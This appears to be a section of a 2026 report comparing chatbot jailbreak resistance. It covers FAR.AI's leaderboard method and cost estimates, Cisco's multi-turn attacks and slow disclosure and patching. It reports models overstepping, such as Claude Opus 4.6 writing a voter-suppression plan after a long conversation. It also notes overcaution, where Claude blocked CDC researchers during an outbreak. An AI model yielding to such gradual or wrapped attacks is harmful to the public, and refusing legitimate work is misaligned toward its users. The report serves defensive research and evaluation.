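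Both proposals resemble the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) looks for lessons in that history and in two later systems, EPSS and SSVC, which exist partly because a severity score leaves important questions open. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do about it. Anthropic's scale adds all these considerations into one number, so a hard-to-find jailbreak with a large capability gain could get the same total as a weaker, widely known one, even though the two call for different responses.

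Jailbreaks are also harder to define than software flaws. Engineers can usually trace a software flaw to specific code and check whether a correction has removed it. The many versions of DAN showed that jailbreaks lack such clear boundaries, so assessors have to decide whether a reworded prompt is a new jailbreak or an old one that a patch failed to stop. Their decision affects the scores for breadth and discoverability. Anthropic acknowledges that software flaws are generally easier to find and fix.

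Other critics are more concerned with who does the scoring. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that companies listen to reports from FAR.AI, the research organisation he leads, which tests models for many developers before release. But the companies dispute how severe the findings are, decide on their own when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act at all. Among the leading developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report a jailbreak.

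A shared scale would give the two sides common terms for such disputes, but it would not resolve them if the developer still assigned the score. Assessors can easily disagree about capability gain, because it depends on which other tools they compare the model with and how hard they try to get the same result from those tools. Anthropic and the government disagreed about almost exactly this in June. Independent testers could make the comparison for both sides, as CAISI did for Fable 5's safeguards, but they would need access to the report, the model and its rivals before officials had to decide.

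## July to December 2026: how the leading chatbots compare

The argument over Fable 5 showed how little anyone knew about the relative strength of different companies' safeguards. Companies usually compare a new model only with their own previous one. On July 29, 2026, FAR.AI published the AI Security Leaderboard, a common test of four flagship models: Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Hundreds of reusable wrappers worked against two of the models, and none worked against the other two.

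### How FAR.AI tested them

Every wrapper had one part that carried the harmful request. It could also have supporting parts, a change to the form of the text, and a fixed follow-up message sent after the first reply. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The red-teamer favoured parts that tend to work but didn't tailor them to any particular model or subject.

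The researchers used 360 harmful requests, 72 on each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Half were plainly harmful, and the rest were technical questions, reviewed by outside experts, that had few legitimate uses. Without a jailbreak, the models refused nearly all of them. Even when the researchers made each request ten times, Fable 5 never gave real help, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini each gave it on one request, and Grok on 15.

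Trying every wrapper on every request would have taken more than two million conversations, so the team tested in three stages. They first tried each wrapper on eight requests per subject. If it succeeded on at least half of them for a given model, they tried it on 24 new requests on that subject, and if it succeeded on half of those, on all 72. They counted a wrapper as universal if it succeeded on three quarters of the 72. The early stages probably discarded few good wrappers, since one with a 75% success rate has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight requests.

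Three automated graders, all running on a small OpenAI model, judged the replies. One checked whether the reply gave usable help, another checked whether it addressed the request, and the third counted how many items it contained from a prepared list of harmful details. A reply counted as a jailbreak only if it satisfied all three. To check the graders, FAR.AI staff labelled 600 replies by hand. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

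The second error rate makes the test stricter than it looks. If the graders missed successes at the same rate for every kind of answer, a wrapper that truly succeeded on 95% of requests would score about 73% and narrowly fail to count as universal. In practice the graders probably miss thin answers more often than detailed ones, so the effect on the best wrappers should be smaller, but the published counts are still more likely too low than too high. The error rates may also be slightly too low. Staff first measured a miss rate of 28.5%, then re-examined only the replies on which they and the graders had disagreed, which can only make the graders look more accurate. Nobody checked whether the jailbroken answers were correct.

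### The results

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random wrappers | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen wrappers | Average spend per jailbreak found by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The table includes every wrapper that was universal for at least one of the five subjects. On Grok, 77% of the experienced red-teamer's wrappers were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The red-teamer's wrappers also worked on three or more subjects much more often than the random ones.

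Random wrappers worked best on almost exactly the same subjects as the ones the red-teamer chose, so the red-teamer's expertise didn't uncover new kinds of weakness. The red-teamer had mostly left out parts that add nothing or make a wrapper worse, and a patient amateur could learn to do the same from the results of a random search.

FAR.AI also tested some older models, and found no universal jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either. The ten biological jailbreaks that the red-teamer's wrappers found on Grok 4.3 no longer worked on Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 overall. Resistance therefore differed more between companies than between one model and its successor, which fits UK AISI's view that resistance depends mainly on how much effort a company makes.

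### What a jailbreak costs

The $58 for Grok is what FAR.AI spent on its random search divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,700. It is an average price for buying in bulk. Someone who wants only one jailbreak would test wrappers one at a time and stop at the first success. Timm and colleagues estimate that person's cost as

c × [K₁ + s(K₂ − K₁)] × (V / W) × D

Here c is the price of one query. K₁ is the number of queries in a quick first test (8), K₂ is the number needed to confirm that a wrapper is universal (103), and s is the share of wrappers that pass the first test. V is the number of wrappers available and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker must go through V/W wrappers to find one that passes both. D is at least 1 and corrects for successful wrappers that are near copies of each other, because ten versions of one idea are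 harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas.

Suppose a query costs 20 cents, one wrapper in ten passes the quick test, one in twenty is universal, and none are near copies. The attacker then needs 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries per wrapper and 350 queries in all, which cost $70. Skipping the quick test would raise the bill to $412.

The researchers estimate that one universal jailbreak would cost between $102 and $206 for Grok, depending on the subject, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. They assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, and they offer these estimates as a way to compare models, not as market prices.

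The launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, is less precise. It prices hacking help from Grok at $24, although by the one-at-a-time estimate hacking was the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable subjects. It also says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain, but neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok in biology. These slips don't change the practical conclusion, because almost anyone could afford any of these sums.

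Biology was the exception for Gemini too, probably because of filtering. The researchers recorded how often each company's system blocked a plain harmful request before the model began to answer.

| Subject | Grok 4.5: requests blocked | Grok 4.5: cost of one jailbreak | Gemini 3.1 Pro: requests blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost of one jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 |
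| Biological | 82% | None found | 99% | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 |
| Hacking | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 |

Fable 5's system blocked every request on all five subjects before the model answered. Input filters don't fully explain how well the chatbots resisted jailbreaks, though. Grok's filter blocked more than a third of the chemical requests, but chemistry was still its cheapest subject to jailbreak. GPT-5.6 Sol's system blocked only 1% of chemical requests and 8% of those about explosives before the model answered, yet no wrapper was universal on either subject, so the model's own refusals or some later check must have stopped others.

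### What "none found" means

A thousand failures do not prove that success is impossible. If a share p of all the possible wrappers were universal for Fable 5, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

This probability falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so FAR.AI can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three wrappers in a thousand work. But the components combine into more than a hundred million wrappers, so about 300,000 could still work.

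The red-teamer's 500 failures suggest that the true share is much smaller. On Grok, the chosen wrappers succeeded twelve times as often as the random ones. If the same ratio held for Fable 5, a 0.3% success rate for random wrappers would mean about 18 successes among the 500 chosen ones, but there were none. This reasoning is informal because nobody knows whether the red-teamer's experience with weaker models helps against one that resisted every attempt.

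From the same limit, FAR.AI estimates that anyone searching in this way would probably have to spend more than $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. The estimate is the same for any model where the search found nothing, so it doesn't show which of the two is stronger. An attacker could also spend less. If 0.3% of wrappers worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one in the first hundred.

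A more serious gap is that every wrapper was fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which they describe as particularly effective against the most robust models but much more expensive to run. Nasr and colleagues had used such attacks to defeat defences that looked nearly perfect against fixed ones. By August 3, less than a week after the leaderboard appeared, Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper had cited a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

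Anthropic's models have also become harder to jailbreak, though it is still possible. In June 2026, 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI flaws, reported that its count of working bypasses had fallen from 130 to 91 to 11 over successive Anthropic releases. The last figure came from the new model's first day, so part of the fall reflects how little time people had spent trying to break it. The July results are good evidence that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resist low-effort, ready-made attacks, but little evidence of how they would hold up against a skilled person working for weeks.

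### Why a patched prompt leaves the weakness behind

FAR.AI tested which jailbreaks worked after whatever patching the companies had done, and found hundreds of universal ones for Grok and Gemini. The test doesn't measure how many of the public prompts FAR.AI drew on still work in their original wording, because it reworded most of them and did not run the originals for comparison.

The way wrappers fit together helps explain this. FAR.AI had 23 ways of carrying a request. If a developer made its model completely immune to one of them, an attacker could still combine each of the other 22 with the same supporting parts. Real patches usually achieve less than complete immunity, so a known jailbreak can fail in its famous wording but still work when reworded or combined with a different trick.

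Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol show that this vulnerability isn't inevitable, at least for fixed attacks involving a few serious subjects. FAR.AI attributes their resistance to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025. It argues that the other developers could copy defences that are already public and in use.

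To press them to do so, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model fails if a known or easily discovered version of these techniques reliably gets usable help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking. A company whose model fails has neglected defences its competitors already run, but a model that passes isn't necessarily secure. FAR.AI recommends that developers meet the standard by monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activations, filtering input and output independently, training the model to rank instructions by source, and testing combinations of jailbreaks instead of single prompts. It suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

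A minimum standard like this is sensible, and easier to agree on than a definition of "secure". But it sets no limit on refusals of harmless requests, so a chatbot that refused every chemistry question would do very well on that subject. Overblocking can hinder legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Claude blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. A government that adopted the standard would need to measure both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals.

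### Conversations that approach a subject gradually

In July 2026 the networking company Cisco made headlines with a result that seems to contradict FAR.AI's. Constantin reports that Cisco's researchers got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information about biological weapons within five turns of conversation by gradually steering around the models' restrictions.

Cisco also compared 15 models, most of them older than FAR.AI's four. Depending on the model, single-message attacks succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, and attacks over several turns between 8% and 88%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-message success rate, at 2.2%, but its rate rose to 11.2% over several turns. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 2.7% to 24.7%. The rate rose by more than 54 percentage points for both Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1 that did not reason before answering.

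A gradual approach can work because no single message needs to look dangerous and the model is continuing a conversation in which it has already helped. But Cisco found that three Amazon models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-message attacks. Each extra turn also gives the safeguards another chance to detect the harmful goal.

The 88% in Constantin's headline matches the worst multi-turn result among Cisco's 15 models, so it shouldn't be read as the rate for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini on questions about biological weapons. Cisco also reports the share of attacks that succeeded, while FAR.AI counts wrappers that work on three quarters of the requests in a subject. If every attack on a model worked on a quarter of the requests, Cisco's method would give a success rate of 25% and FAR.AI's would find no universal jailbreaks. "Information about biological weapons" may also be a lower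 bar than the specific, usable detail that FAR.AI's graders required. Both results can be correct. The best-defended chatbots resist fixed wrappers, but a person who adapts to their replies can sometimes still get them to answer harmful requests.

In Cisco's comparison, switching on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, with everything else unchanged, cut the success rate of jailbreak conversations by 45 percentage points. The Princeton study of small open models had found much less benefit from reasoning. When a model's reasoning is optional, people using a product built on it usually can't tell whether the product's developer has switched it on.

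Chatbots remain easier to jailbreak on subjects with weaker protection. In October 2026, *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described how a prolonged conversation alone led Claude Opus 4.6 to write an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting. The plan named three target cities and proposed 135 fake TikTok personas, with 3,000 more accounts to flood the comments. FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't cover this kind of request. Opus 4.6 was an older model by then, and a single success doesn't show how often the method works.

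### Rankings that disagree

Other organisations also rank chatbots, and their results for GPT-5.4 differ widely. It was barely behind the other model whose single-message rate appears above, and it ranked fourth best on the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* run by F5, a security company. 0DIN ranked it the riskiest model, because 492 of 1,385 probes (36%) succeeded. 0DIN uses exploits that researchers have already shown to work, so its rates should be higher than those from a general collection of attacks. Two models' scores can be compared only if both faced the same attacks under the same rules for success.

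F5's list includes some newer models and ranks Grok 4.7 third, above Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1. SpaceXAI may have improved its safeguards since July, or F5's attacks may exploit different weaknesses from FAR.AI's. Only 0.3 points separate third place from fifth, so the exact order means little.

All four models in FAR.AI's July test now have successors, among them Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The July ranks may not apply to these newer models, because a company can improve quickly on one subject and get worse on others, as happened with Grok 4.5. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models come out.

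### How long a reported jailbreak lasts

Anthropic had a new classifier ready within three weeks of Amazon's report in June, but it had reason to hurry because its main product was offline and the US government was waiting. Developers have responded less well to other reports.

The longest-running case may be a jailbreak called Inception, which relies on a fictional scenario. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) described it in April. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. Almost identical wording worked on the chatbots of eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, making this one of the clearest published examples of transfer. The centre rated the jailbreak low in severity by itself but thought its reach made it more dangerous.

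CERT/CC had told most of the companies about the jailbreak on March 6. Its note says various vendors had changed their services to stop it. Of the seven companies in CERT/CC's records, only DeepSeek had sent a statement by the end of April. DeepSeek called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in its system's design.

On December 5, 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a complaint from a security researcher who had worked with CERT staff at the same university. The researcher had found seven jailbreaks that drew dangerous information from large language models. Two of them worked on Claude, and the researcher reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". Shortly before Anthropic's stock market flotation, the researcher retried one of the two, also called Inception, and says that exactly the same prompts still worked on Claude. The researcher also says that Anthropic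 did not answer further reports, and that even a crude blacklist should have caught the prompts.

If this is the jailbreak from CERT/CC's note, Anthropic had known of it for about 21 months. But we have only one side's account, and "resolved" could mean several things. Anthropic might have patched one model and then released another without the patch. It might have cut the success rate from, say, 90% to 5%, so that someone who retried would still sometimes succeed. Or it might have decided that the answers were too general to matter, since the examples in the report range from petrol bombs to advice on enriching uranium. Releasing a model without the patch would be the most embarrassing, because a company can prevent that by testing each new model against old jailbreaks.

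A patch may also never reach older models. *Claude : des garde-fous sexuels faciles à contourner* (Begeek, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic was still selling access to three older models, Opus 4.6, Opus 3 and Haiku 4.5, and that a simple method got around their rules against explicit sexual content. Two of the three were also available through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services. The researcher who reported this apparently got no real answer. Programmers often stay with an old model because their software depends on it, so a jailbreak can keep working on older models for years after a developer fixes its newest chatbot.

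Other companies have also been slow to respond. Futurism reported that researchers at Ben-Gurion University found a jailbreak still worked on many leading models more than seven months after its discovery. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. The email had screenshots that included partly redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

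These cases don't show how long a typical jailbreak lasts, because people complain about reports that companies ignore but seldom write about patches that arrive on time. No public record shows how long companies usually take to fix a jailbreak, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to supply the data for such a record.

They blame much of the delay on the reporting process. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. It directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe a method. The two companies whose models did worst in FAR.AI's test were among those without a proper channel for jailbreak reports. Two companies are too few to prove a connection, but a developer that doesn't collect reports will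 have fewer attacks to train against.

OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports about weapons through bounty programmes that require a non-disclosure agreement. Keeping a jailbreak secret until it is fixed protects the public from criminals who could use it, but Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company whose chatbot has the same weakness. For a jailbreak like Inception, seven developers could remain unaware of the weakness while one fixes it. Anthropic's newer programme for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no such agreement and lets researchers tell other affected companies, though it pays nothing.

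The pair propose an independent clearing house that would receive jailbreak reports, grade them, tell every affected company at once and publish a general outline of the method after a fixed period. Software security has worked roughly this way for decades. In July 2026, a group of American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that already sends reports about AI into CERT/CC's process. The tool's success depends on whether companies respond, and Inception was first reported through CERT/CC.

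### Will misusers simply move to the weakest model?

FAR.AI subtitled its announcement "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". In this view, Anthropic's safeguards mostly redirect misuse to other models, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok.

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of jailbreaking Model A, whose help would be worth 100 on some scale, and a 90% chance of jailbreaking Model B, whose help would be worth 70. The attacker can expect 1 from A and 63 from B, and so will choose B. Making B ten times harder to jailbreak would cut the expected help to about 6, but doing the same to A would change nothing, because the attacker would still choose B. If only A could do the task, B's help would be worth nothing, and the attacker's chance of getting help would depend on A's safeguards.

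The argument is therefore strong when many models can give the same help, but weak when only the most capable one can. US officials singled out Fable 5 on the grounds that it could give help other models couldn't. Such a lead seldom lasts, since competitors usually catch up, but a delay of a few months gives people time to prepare.

Real attackers don't all take the easiest route, either. In July 2026, *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* (Antipov, 2026) reported that a criminal had turned a jailbreak of Claude into a paid service for attackers, a case connected with the security company Cato Networks. Customers would have little reason to pay for a way into Claude if they thought a less guarded chatbot was just as good. Other attackers learn to jailbreak chatbots themselves. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Gleave, discusses the terrorist group Boko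 Haram, whose cells have trained one another in jailbreaking. A group with this skill can switch to whichever model is easiest to jailbreak at the time.

Moving between chatbots also has drawbacks for the attacker. Each failed attempt can alert another company's monitors, and an impulsive person may give up after a few refusals. FAR.AI describes this as a race between the attacker's patience and the chance of detection. Its leaderboard shortens the search a little by showing which models are weakest, but FAR.AI withholds the working prompts and gave the companies the full report before publication.

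The available model with the weakest safeguards may not be on the leaderboard. FAR.AI used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, to write harmful requests and sample answers for its test. It also used open models to rate the requests, because commercial models often refused. If Google and SpaceXAI met the Minimal Standard, misusers would lose two convenient and capable chatbots, but they could still use a jailbroken open model, as FAR.AI did.
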